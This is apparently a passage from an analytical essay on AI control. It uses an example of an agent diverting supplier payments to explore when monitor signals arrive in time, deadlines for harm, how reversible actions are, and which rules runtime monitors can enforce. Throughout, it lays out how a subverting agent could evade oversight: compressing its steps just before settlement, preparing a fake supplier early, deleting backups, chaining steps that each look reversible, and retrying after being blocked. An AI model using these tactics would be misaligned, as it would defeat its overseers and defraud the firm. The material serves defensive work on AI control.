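The same method works for payments. For example, a firm might leave its batch open until it settles at 4:00. The agent changes a supplier's account number at 3:20 (40 minutes left), prepares a payment to that supplier at 3:45 (15 minutes left), and adds the payment to the batch at 3:57 (3 minutes left). The monitor detects these steps with probability 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and its signals always reach the clerk instantly.

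The monitor has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% chance of missing all three steps, so it has a 97.5% chance of detecting the diversion at some point. But if the response takes 10 minutes, a signal at 3:57 comes too late. The critical detection point is 3:45, when the agent prepares the payment, and the chance of detection by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The EASI formula gives the same result, since P(R|A) is 1 for the first two steps and 0 for the last, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

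If the firm cuts the response to 2 minutes, the clerk can also act on a signal at 3:57, and the chance of detection in time rises to 97.5% with the same monitor. If the response takes 20 minutes, only the change of account number comes early enough, and the chance falls to 50%. If it takes longer than 40 minutes, the chance is zero.

If the times were exact, the firm would gain nothing by cutting its response from 14 minutes to 10, because the clerk could use the same two signals either way. When response times vary, the benefit changes gradually instead of in jumps. If the response averages 14 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the clerk meets the 15-minute limit only about 60% of the time, and EASI gives 65% instead of 75%. Cutting the average to 10 minutes with the same standard deviation raises the EASI result to 73%.

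Multiplying the miss probabilities is valid only if the misses are independent. If the monitor always either catches both of the first two steps or misses both, the chance of detection in time is only 50% when the response takes 10 minutes.

More seriously, nothing forces the agent to start at 3:20. At a nuclear site, concrete and steel barriers delay an intruder, and Rodriguez and Snell use the shortest time in which an intruder could get past each one. But a program could take all three steps within a few seconds at 3:57. The firm with the 2-minute response would still catch it 97.5% of the time, but the firm with the 10-minute response never would.

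Some steps may run at the same time. In a framework for assessing nuclear sites, Tsvetan Tsvetkov models the intruders' remaining time as a network of tasks, a method from project planning. Tasks can run in parallel, so the time left is the duration of whichever chain of dependent tasks takes the longest. This seems to fit software better than adding up every step, since one agent may be able to start several processes at once.

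The firm therefore has to enforce the delays it relies on. The payment system could block the use of a new account number for the first 25 minutes, and block the preparation of any payment in the last 15 minutes before settlement. The agent would then have to change the account number at least 40 minutes before settlement, and the 75% figure would apply whenever the agent started.

### Detection rates without times

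Consider a protocol that relies entirely on a signal followed by an intervention. For it to be sound with bound ε, every strategy in *S* that would otherwise be certain to cause harm must satisfy

Pr(time to signal + response time ≤ time to deadline) ≥ 1 − ε.

A detection rate is the probability that a signal comes at all. It can't be lower than the probability that the signal comes in time, but it can be much higher. A detection rate of 80% therefore means that ε is at least 20%, but a rate of 97.5% doesn't mean that ε is small.

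A monitor's overall detection rate can be much higher than the rate at which it detects diversions in time. Suppose a second monitor detects the three payment steps with probability 0.1, 0.1 and 0.97. Its overall detection rate is 97.6%, slightly better than the first monitor's, but with a 10-minute response it detects only 19% of diversions in time. A third monitor detects each of the first two steps with probability 0.6 and never detects the last. Its overall rate is only 84%, but all of those detections are in time. A firm with a 10-minute response that ranked the three monitors by overall detection rate would put them in the reverse of their order by in-time detection.

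The way people test monitors can easily hide this. If a tester gives the first monitor complete records of finished payments and counts how many diversions it flags, it scores 97.5%. Those records include the evidence from 3:57, and the score doesn't show how much the result depended on it. The tester could more usefully report that the monitor detects 50% of diversions with at least 40 minutes left, 75% with at least 15 and 97.5% with at least 3. A firm that had measured its own response time could then look up the figure that applies to it.

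### Routes nobody thought of

All these figures are for a path that someone has written down. Bennett acknowledged in 1977 that EASI's usefulness depends on how well the user can identify the important sequences of action, and Sasser noted that the method doesn't identify which ones to analyze. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, the record of a later version for personal computers, stresses that analysts must identify the most critical scenarios for each target to avoid overlooking vulnerabilities. If nobody monitors a route, as in the earlier refunds example, the chance of interruption there is zero, whatever chance the calculation gives for payments.

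Analysts can map the routes an intruder could take, which works better than listing stories about intruders. The adversary sequence diagram in Rodriguez and Snell's title maps a site as a series of areas separated by doors, walls and fences. Their sample site has 13 such elements, which combine into 72 routes to the target, or 5,184 if the intruder also has to get out. By measuring those 13 elements, the analysts cover every route on the map. They then judge the site by its weakest route because they presume an adversary will find it, which is the same worst-case reasoning that soundness requires.

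In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design Using a Multi Path Analysis*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath simulated attacks on a hypothetical nuclear site to see how much the choice of route matters. The guards interrupted 86% of intruders who chose their route at random and 83% of those who knew the layout, the protection and the critical detection point. At this site, at least, losing delay was worse than losing detection. The guards interrupted 81% of the knowledgeable intruders when an insider disabled detection on their path, and 77% when the insider removed delay instead.

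But a map can also leave out a route. Rodriguez and Snell give the example of a room that shares a wall with an outer part of the building, so an intruder can skip a layer of protection by going through the wall. The diagram can include this "jump" only if someone has noticed the wall. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011) found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies a creative adversary might use, or their probabilities, although it concluded that structured thinking about risk could still improve security.

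The objection seems right about what a path model can prove. P(I) is a bound only for the paths in the model, and the firm can't claim it for all of *S* without a separate argument that there are no others. Sandia's own slides say that analyzing a single path "does not prove adequacy". But the calculation can show that a protocol is inadequate. If one known route gives the firm a 75% chance of acting in time, the agent has a 25% chance of success, so ε must be at least 25%. Any routes the firm has missed can only raise that minimum.

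The firm can also rely less on the map by putting a check where many routes meet. A diverted payment must be in the batch when the batch settles, however the agent got it there. If the firm closes the batch at 3:30 and the monitor examines the whole list within a minute, a clerk with a 19-minute response time can recall a flagged payment by 3:50. The timing condition then holds even for routes into the batch that nobody has imagined. The check still depends on the monitor recognizing the bad payment, and it misses money that leaves as a refund, because refunds never enter the batch.

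## The last moment at which harm can still be prevented

The agent diverted its payment at 3:10, and the payment would have become final at 4:00. The unpaid supplier might have complained three weeks later. Any of these could be called the time of the harm, but the deadline for oversight is the moment the loss becomes unavoidable. Here that is 4:00, because the clerk could still prevent the loss until then and nobody could afterward.

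A firm that treats the harmful act as the deadline for preventing harm gives up too early. It may assume a payment is lost as soon as the agent has prepared it, and never arrange for anyone to recall it. Treating the damage as the deadline is worse, because the firm will think it has three weeks to read its warnings.

The deadline also depends on what the firm counts as harm. So far, a diverted payment has counted as harm once it settles. If the firm instead counted only money it never gets back, the deadline would be later whenever the receiving bank can freeze the account. But the agent picks the account, and it could pick one that somebody empties within a minute. To claim soundness, the firm therefore has to use the earlier deadline.

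Safety engineers make a similar choice. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, on the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, distinguishes a "hazardous event", which can cause harm, from a "harmful event", which has caused it. A reactor vessel bursting is a hazardous event, and the number of people hurt depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away. Engineers can't count on the area being empty, so they time their safety systems to prevent the burst.

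### Process safety time

A typical safety system has a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. When the sensor's reading crosses a set value, called the trip point, the logic unit closes the valve. IEC 61511 calls the time available the process safety time. It runs from a failure in the process or its ordinary controls to the moment the hazardous event would occur if the safety system did nothing.

Ed Marszal, who sits on the standard's committee and runs the consultancy Kenexis, objects that the safety system can't use much of this time. In his example, a reactor's coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the reactor warms up through its normal range before the temperature reaches the trip point. Until then, the safety system has nothing to react to. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from PTQ, a trade magazine for refinery engineers, therefore splits process safety time into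 the time to trip and the time available for the response.

Suppose the temperature takes ten minutes to reach the trip point and the vessel bursts four minutes later, so the process safety time is 14 minutes. By a common rule of thumb, a safety system should finish within half that time, or seven minutes. But a system that takes seven minutes from the trip point will close the valve three minutes after the vessel bursts.

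The rule makes more sense if the clock starts at the trip point, as it does in *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for safety engineers. With four minutes between the trip and the harm, the rule gives the valve two minutes to close and leaves two to spare. One of Dearden's reasons for this starting point is that nobody may know when the original failure occurred. Marszal said in January 2025 that the next edition of the standard would base its response requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which also leaves out the time before the trip. Marszal starts the clock slightly later, when the heat has reached the sensor through its protective metal sleeve. But PTQ counts such delays as part of the response, and gives 5 to 40 seconds as typical for the sleeve.

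Any of these starting points can work if the engineer measures both the available time and the response time from it. It is a mistake to measure the available time from the failure but the response time from the alarm. Counting backwards from settlement is easiest for the firm, since it knows when the batch settles but may not know when the subversion began. Subtracting the clerk's 19-minute response from the settlement time gave 3:41 as the latest useful time for a signal.

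There are also two definitions of when the clock stops. The more general standard, IEC 61508, as Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes it, stops the clock at "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent the hazardous event. This can be well before the event, because a hot vessel takes time to cool after someone closes a valve. This definition is also closer to the deadline as defined here. If the bank needs five minutes to process a recall, the clerk has to send it by 3:55, unless the firm has already included those five minutes in her response time.

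The half in the rule of thumb is fairly arbitrary. Dearden says the margin is there to absorb any slowing of the equipment, for example as valves start to stick. A system that uses half the available time when new can become twice as slow before it responds too late. Over ten years, it could slow by 10% of its original response time every year, a rate he finds "disconcertingly high". For parts that shouldn't slow down noticeably, he suggests allowing 0.5% a year, so a system built from them could use about 95% of the available time. Marszal also rejects the half rule and asks only that the whole response take less than the available time.

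As with the lunch break, the clerk's margin has to cover the slowest response the agent could exploit, which may take more or less than double the usual response time. According to Analog Devices, the standard used by industrial network engineers similarly requires them to calculate the worst-case response time, and accepts measurements only as a check that the calculation is plausible.

### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

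A coolant pump doesn't choose when to fail, but a government that wants a nuclear weapon can choose when to divert material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states without nuclear weapons are not doing this. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) derives its requirements for timely detection from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared these times with the agency's detection goals, which applied where it had not yet concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities:

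| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In setting the conversion times, the IAEA very cautiously assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs and tested its processes, perhaps by making dummy parts from substitute materials. It also assumes that the state has made, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. It makes these assumptions because no one can rule out that a state has these capabilities. The times don't include transporting the material to the plant or assembling the finished device.

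How much time an inspector has depends heavily on whether the state has already built a reprocessing plant. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a small, hastily built plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Such a plant could start running four to six months after construction began, and would produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week later. An inspector who counted from the start of construction would expect to have months. But if the state had secretly built the plant beforehand, it might need little more than a week once it had the fuel.

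The payment agent can prepare in the same way, for example by inventing a supplier weeks before it diverts any money. Unless the payment system enforces a delay between the steps, the firm should therefore count the time it has to respond from the last step, when the agent adds the payment to the batch.

Cochran considers 7 to 10 days a reasonable estimate of the time needed to turn metal into bomb parts. By his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the detection goal was then a month. A state that diverted metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. If inspectors came on a random day each month, they would have about a one in three chance of arriving during a given ten-day period. Cochran reports that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals called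 for, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

His other objection would apply even if the inspectors had met their goals. The edition of the glossary he quotes says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which leaves almost no time for a response beyond the days needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Cochran doubts that the agency's staff could finish reporting to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the state had its weapon, and diplomatic pressure would take even longer.

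The IAEA now tailors its inspections to each state, so the goals from 2005 may not describe its current practice. The agency also aims to deter states through the risk of early detection. That risk may deter a state even if nobody could stop it in time, but it may not deter a subverting model.

### Which actions an overseer can undo

For an AI agent, the deadline depends mostly on whether, and for how long, someone can undo the action. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide an agent's actions into four classes. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions can be undone exactly. Compensable actions have only an acceptable remedy, such as canceling a ticket for a fee. For irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data without a backup, any remedy is impossible or too expensive.

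*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a similar scale with an extra level for actions that are hard to recover from, for example because recovery requires help from a person or an outside organization. It classes deliberately disclosing information to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipients may already have read it.

Each action has its own deadline:

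| Action by the agent | Possible remedy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the copy | When the backup expires, or earlier if someone needs the file |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | None | The deletion |
| Adding a payment to the batch | Recall it | Settlement |
| Sending a secret to an outsider | None | The sending |

If an action's harm can't be remedied, the warning must arrive before the action, while the overseer can still stop the agent or hold the action. A leaked password is a partial exception. The firm can't make an outsider forget it, but it can still prevent a break-in by changing the password before anyone uses it.

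An action can also change class over time. A payment that the clerk can recall at 3:59 is irreversible at 4:01, although the agent has done nothing in between. A firm that labels its payment tool "reversible" therefore also has to record how long each payment stays reversible.

Zhai and colleagues argue that better software can't remove these limits. A more capable planner can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. A firm can only change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or schedule irreversible steps last. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, also treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and recommends human approval at important checkpoints such as irreversible actions.

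### When an undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or program doing the undo must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the agent changes a supplier's account number, the clerk needs the old number and permission to restore it, and she has to do so before a payment to the new number settles.

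The overseer often has to prepare to undo an action before it happens. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that deleting a database destroys the information needed to restore it. Its system therefore has every tool save a copy before acting, and provides a script that can reverse the action. The system erases the saved copies once the agent's work becomes final, so the action can be reversed this way only until then. According to the paper, external emails and executed payments can't be undone like this.

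An undo can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit to a separate paragraph, and then restored the file to its state before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits affected the same line, the software left the conflict for a person to resolve. If the firm restored this morning's supplier list, it would lose every legitimate change made since then. The firm's response time has to include the time needed to sort out which changes to keep.

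Even a well-designed undo may only work some of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes an undo that may succeed from one that is guaranteed to. In its example, a shopping agent places an order and then wants to restore its cart. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search for the item and add it to the cart again, at a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12. But the item may repeatedly sell out just before the agent adds it, forcing the agent to search again. The agent is sure to succeed eventually under the usual assumption that every possible outcome happens sooner or later, but there is no limit on the cost.

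The firm faces this question about recalls when the limited resource is time. Suppose a recall request takes two minutes and fails one time in five, and the clerk can try again after a failure. With unlimited time she would almost surely succeed, but six minutes allow only three attempts, and all three fail 1 time in 125. The firm has to add that chance to ε. It would also need a reason to think that the agent can't make the requests fail more often.

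Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has to undo it. Most of this research is about agents that make honest mistakes. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system, SagaLLM, in which recovery relies on instructions that a language model wrote in advance. That may be adequate for a failed hotel booking, but a subverting model could write recovery instructions that don't work. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) is stricter and counts an action as reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. Deleting a file from a remote store outside that system's control is therefore irreversible. For control, an overseer should also assume no help from the agent, and so should keep both the backups and the power to recall out of the agent's reach.

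Labels are an uncertain guide to whether an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use and classed 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings the AI proposed. Still, one of the scale's designers disagreed with the registry on about half the sample, so a firm would do better to test each undo procedure than to trust the tool's label.

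### Reversible steps in an irreversible sequence

An overseer can undo a whole sequence of steps by reversing them from last to first, provided that each undo restores everything exactly as it was. In practice, an undo may leave something out, or reversing the whole series may take too long.

Suppose the supplier register stores each account number and the one before it. The agent replaces a supplier's real number with a fraudulent one, then replaces that with a second fraudulent number. The clerk can restore the real number after the first change, but after the second can restore only the first fraudulent number. Each change seems reversible because the clerk is thinking only of the number on the screen, but each also overwrites the saved number, which no one can restore.

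An agent can also disclose data through steps that change nothing. Reading a confidential file doesn't alter it, and neither does visiting a web page, but a request to an outside website can carry the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, treats any action that could send data out as irreversible. In recorded runs that included 29 harmful actions they could identify, the rule would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based only on whether an action reads or writes. The additional 11 all depended on treating web visits as a way to send data out.

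An overseer can also run out of time to undo a long sequence of actions. If each recall takes the clerk three minutes and she learns at 3:10 that 20 payments are fraudulent, recalling them all would take an hour. By 4:00 she will have recalled only 16, even though she had time to recall any one of the 20. The firm could fix this with a single command that cancels the batch, but every honest supplier in it would then have to wait.

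A rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions could miss all three cases. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns that agents may chain actions in unanticipated sequences that turn minor errors into major problems. The warning is about errors and outside attackers, but a subverting model could look for such sequences deliberately.

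One solution is to treat the whole sequence as a unit. Databases have long done this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all get canceled. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's entire task. The task takes effect only if the result meets stated conditions; otherwise, the system undoes or compensates for the intermediate steps. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and Liu (2026) have the agent make its reversible changes in a separate copy and hold outgoing actions in an "effect outbox" until the system has checked the task. The deadline for the whole sequence is then when the task takes effect.

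This helps only with effects that stay inside the transaction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds little research on rollback and notes that such designs assume the original state can be reconstructed, which is false after an irreversible external effect. Someone also has to decide where a transaction ends. If each hour's payments form one transaction, the agent could change an account number in one hour and use it in the next, and both transactions might pass their checks.

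The agent may be able to bring the deadline forward. If the firm keeps backups for 30 days, it has up to 30 days to restore a deleted file. But if the agent deletes the backup on Monday and the file on Tuesday, the file is permanently lost on Tuesday. A warning on Wednesday would have been early enough if the backup still existed, but now it is a day late. The firm should either store the backup where the agent can't delete it, or treat the loss of the backup as a harm with its own deadline.

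## What a monitor can prevent and what it can only observe

A program that refuses delete commands can keep a firm's agent from deleting backups, but it can't ensure that someone restores a deleted file before the backup expires, because if nobody acts, there is no command to refuse. Runtime enforcement is the study of which rules a monitor can impose on a running program. Its results cover everything the program might do, as soundness requires, so they suit an overseer worried about subversion.

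### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

An execution is the sequence of actions a program takes, which may go on forever. A rule allows some executions and forbids the rest. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it examines each action just before it happens and can only allow it or permanently halt the program.

Such a monitor can observe only the current execution, so it can enforce a rule only if each execution keeps or breaks that rule by itself. It can't enforce "The payments must reveal nothing about staff salaries", for example, because whether a payment reveals anything depends on what the agent would have paid if the salaries had been different.

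The monitor also can't look ahead. Suppose the actions so far break the rule, but a later action would repair the violation. The agent might never take that action, so the monitor has to halt the agent now. The monitor therefore can't enforce a rule that allows late repairs.

Finally, the monitor has to halt the program at some particular action, so it cannot stop a violation that becomes apparent only after infinitely many actions.

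A rule that meets all these requirements is called a safety property, a technical term that also covers rules about money or privacy. Let σ be an execution and σ[..i] its first i actions. A rule is a safety property if, for every execution σ that breaks it, there is a finite i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also breaks it. In other words, every violation occurs by some finite step, and no later action can undo it. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch and halt cannot enforce rules that are not safety properties.

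"Never pay one supplier more than $50,000 in a day" is a safety property, because the payment that takes the total above $50,000 breaks it for good. "Pay every bill eventually" isn't, because however long a bill has been waiting, the agent may still pay it tomorrow. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing, and halting the seller would guarantee that the service isn't provided.

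Even some safety properties are impossible for a monitor to enforce. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Any violation shows at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the limit is instead measured in the program's own steps, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

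### What a monitor can block

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this exception into a general test. It distinguishes controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, from actions the monitor can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and any execution that has kept the rule so far will still keep it after an event the monitor can only observe. A computer must also be able to decide whether the actions so far can still be part of a permitted execution, and a system that hasn't done anything yet must count as compliant. The paper proves that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

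Two rules about time illustrate the test. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce it by blocking every login until enough time has passed, even though it can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock. The second requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. If the system hasn't delivered after three units, it still hasn't broken the rule. It breaks the rule when a fourth unit passes, and the monitor can't prevent that because it can't stop the clock.

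In another example, a system that fails must reverse its actions from last to first before it does anything else. A monitor that can only observe failures, not prevent them, can't enforce this rule, because a second failure may occur during the reversal.

Suppose the firm's monitor can block anything the agent does but can only observe the clock, the bank and the staff. It can then enforce some rules by halting and not others:

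| Rule | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment to an account number that changed in the last 25 minutes | Yes | The monitor reads the clock and blocks the payment |
| No more than $50,000 a day to one supplier | Yes | The monitor keeps a total and blocks the payment that would exceed it |
| The firm recalls every diverted payment before settlement | No | Settlement comes whether or not anyone acts |
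| The firm pays every bill within 30 days | No | The monitor can't prevent day 31 |
| The firm pays every bill eventually | No | No finite record breaks the rule |
| Payments reveal nothing about salaries | No | The answer depends on other possible executions |

The firm cares most about the third rule. When the agent adds a diverted payment to the batch, it hasn't broken the rule yet, because the clerk may still recall the payment. Settlement breaks the rule, but the monitor can't block settlement, and halting the agent would leave the payment in the batch.

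The firm can work around this by enforcing a stricter rule about something the monitor can block. For example, it could require a payment's account number to match the supplier register before the payment enters the batch. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless executions. The stricter rule also changes the deadline. The clerk can use a signal until 3:41 because she can recall payments. If the firm can only halt the agent, the deadline is the moment the payment enters the batch.

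### Why a hold enforces more than a halt

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. It can suppress an action without halting the program and insert actions the program didn't request. It can therefore hold an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

Suppose a second clerk must approve every payment, and the approval normally comes after the agent has prepared the payment. A payment without approval breaks the rule, so a monitor that can only halt the agent must do so at the first payment. An edit automaton holds each payment until the approval arrives and then releases it. If the clerk never approves a payment, it never goes out, so the payments that have gone out always comply with the rule.

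In this way, an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless execution is acceptable if and only if it keeps returning to points where everything so far is in order. These properties include every safety property and some that a halting monitor can't enforce, such as rules about transactions that are incomplete until their last step.

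The firm's approvals would fail this test if the monitor had to preserve the exact order of events. The agent prepares a payment every 18 seconds, so if an approval takes three minutes, about ten payments are always waiting and there is never a moment when every payment has been approved. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for overlapping uses of shared resources. But their broader definition of enforcement lets a monitor's output differ from the original in ways that don't matter. If the order within a batch makes no difference, the monitor can release each payment as soon as a clerk approves it.

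In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Ray proves a similar result for AI agents. A gate that must allow or block each irreversible action immediately can't enforce the rule that every payment eventually gets a confirmation, but an edit automaton can, by holding the payment back. Letting the gate replace a forbidden action with a different one doesn't enable it to enforce any additional rules. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adopts the edit automaton for agents that reach their tools through a common connection standard. Its monitor inserts a request for the user's confirmation before any high-risk operation, even if the agent tries to approve the operation itself.

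A hold has limits too. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that pretends to send an email and waits for the reply before deciding whether to send it. The reply will never come, because nobody received the email. For the same reason, the firm can't hold a payment until the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. A hold can also change an action's effect, since a payment held too long misses its batch. And a monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

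*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) combines these models by specifying, for each type of action, whether the monitor can block it and whether the monitor can insert it.

| Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Adding a payment to the batch |
| Yes | No | The second clerk's approval, which needs her signing key |
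| No | Yes | A recall, which the treasurer can also order without asking the monitor |
| No | No | Settlement |

The firm's monitor falls between Schneider's, which can block any action but insert none, and the edit automaton, which can block or insert any action. If the firm's monitor can insert a recall, it can enforce the rule that no diverted payment settles, provided that it recognizes the payment and the bank completes the recall before 4:00.

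### When the monitor's information is late

So far, we have assumed that the monitor's observations are up to date. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when they are delayed. It uses a shield, a program that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one.

To build a shield, a computer analyzes a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment moves (for example, another car brakes), and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. The computer finds the states from which the agent can avoid losing indefinitely, whatever the environment does. The shield allows every action that keeps the game within those states, so it can wait to intervene until the last moment at which it can still guarantee safety.

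When observations are delayed, the shield must choose an action using only an old state and the actions it has allowed since then. That action must be safe in every state the environment could have reached in the meantime.

A longer delay can only shrink the set of states from which the shield can guarantee safety. If the shield can guarantee safety from a state with a delay of three steps, it can also do so with a delay of one step, by waiting two more steps before using each piece of information. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use this to save computing time. They solve the game for short delays first and discard every state that is already lost before moving on to longer delays.

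The shields were tested in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection, and the shield controls only one of them. Each step lasts half a second, and in the model, cars speed up or slow down by 2 meters per second every second. So with three steps of delay, the other car's speed may differ by up to 3 meters per second from the last observation. Without a delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger was over. With longer delays, it braked earlier and often switched on and off, because the worst case it had prepared for didn't happen. The shielded car avoided a collision in every test.

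In the other driving scenario, a pedestrian can move one meter per step. The car never broke the safety rule, but the game occasionally reached states where the shield had no safe action left. The researchers attributed this to errors from rounding positions and speeds to a grid. The theory did not guarantee that the car would stay safe in those states. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with three steps of delay.

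In a simpler test, delay reduced how much useful work a robot did. The robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent a collision. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of shield interventions rose from 91 to 122.

A hold can make up for some kinds of delay. Suppose the bank keeps a list of accounts that fraudsters use, and updates reach the firm's monitor up to five minutes late. The firm counts it as harm if it pays an account that was already on the list when the agent prepared the payment. A monitor that has to decide at once can't safely allow any payment, because the bank may have listed the account a minute ago. But if the monitor holds each payment for five minutes, it will have received every update the bank made before the agent prepared the payment.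 The drawback is that the agent has to prepare its last payment at least five minutes before the batch closes.

### Enforcement for language-model agents

The enforcement results hold however a program chooses its actions, so they apply to language models too. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every action that an agent proposes against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to verify mathematical proofs. The rules may refer to the past but never to the future, so a gate can enforce them. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order before changing it, or allow only one change per order. If the evidence for a rule is missing or malformed, the monitor blocks the action.

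Sankar and colleagues proved that the monitor allows an action only if the written rules allow it. In simulated customer-service tasks, five models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the monitor and none with it. The monitor reduced the share of tasks they completed from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when it explained each refusal. The proof covers any behavior by the agent, but it assumes that every action that matters passes through the monitor and that the monitor's information about the world is accurate. These assumptions are versions of the first two premises in the argument for soundness.

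The agent can also react to being blocked. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until they are blocked. One then stops, while the other proposes a new violation. An overseer can't tell which system it has from unblocked runs, however many there are, so Ray recommends running the agent again with the monitor switched on. An overseer guarding against subversion should assume the agent will try again. If the monitor enforces a precise rule, retrying doesn't help the agent, because every new attempt meets the same rule. But if the monitor misses 10% of violations at random, at least one of ten attempts will get through about 65% of the time, unless the overseer stops the agent after the first few.

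### Monitors that predict violations

A monitor that waits until a violation is imminent may leave too little time to respond. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to warn earlier by estimating the chance that an execution will stay safe. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Walking out to fetch a package doesn't break the rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

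Their monitor first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often one combination of facts leads to another. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. With a higher threshold, it intervenes sooner and more often.

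In a driving simulator, the monitor gave some warning before every violation, so its detection rate was 100%. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless, since the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each check. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. A monitor that always raises an alarm can give arbitrarily early warnings, so the 38.66 seconds is little evidence that it can predict violations.

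Wang and colleagues also tested household tasks with a simulated robot controlled by a language model. Without a monitor, 40.6% of the runs were unsafe, and the robot completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor stopped the robot at a threshold of 0.9, only 2.6% of the runs were unsafe, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the monitor instead described the risk to the model and let it reconsider, 14.1% of the runs were unsafe, and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks. This second intervention depends on the model's cooperation, because a subverting model could ignore the warning. The warning would also reveal what the monitor had detected.

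Schneider's argument still applies to a monitor that uses prediction. The monitor can't see the future, so it will sometimes stop an execution that would have been fine and sometimes allow one that goes wrong. How often it makes these mistakes depends on whether the recorded runs resemble what the agent does next. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, fewer than their own analysis requires for a formal guarantee. They also assume that the future depends only on the current facts and not on how the agent got there.

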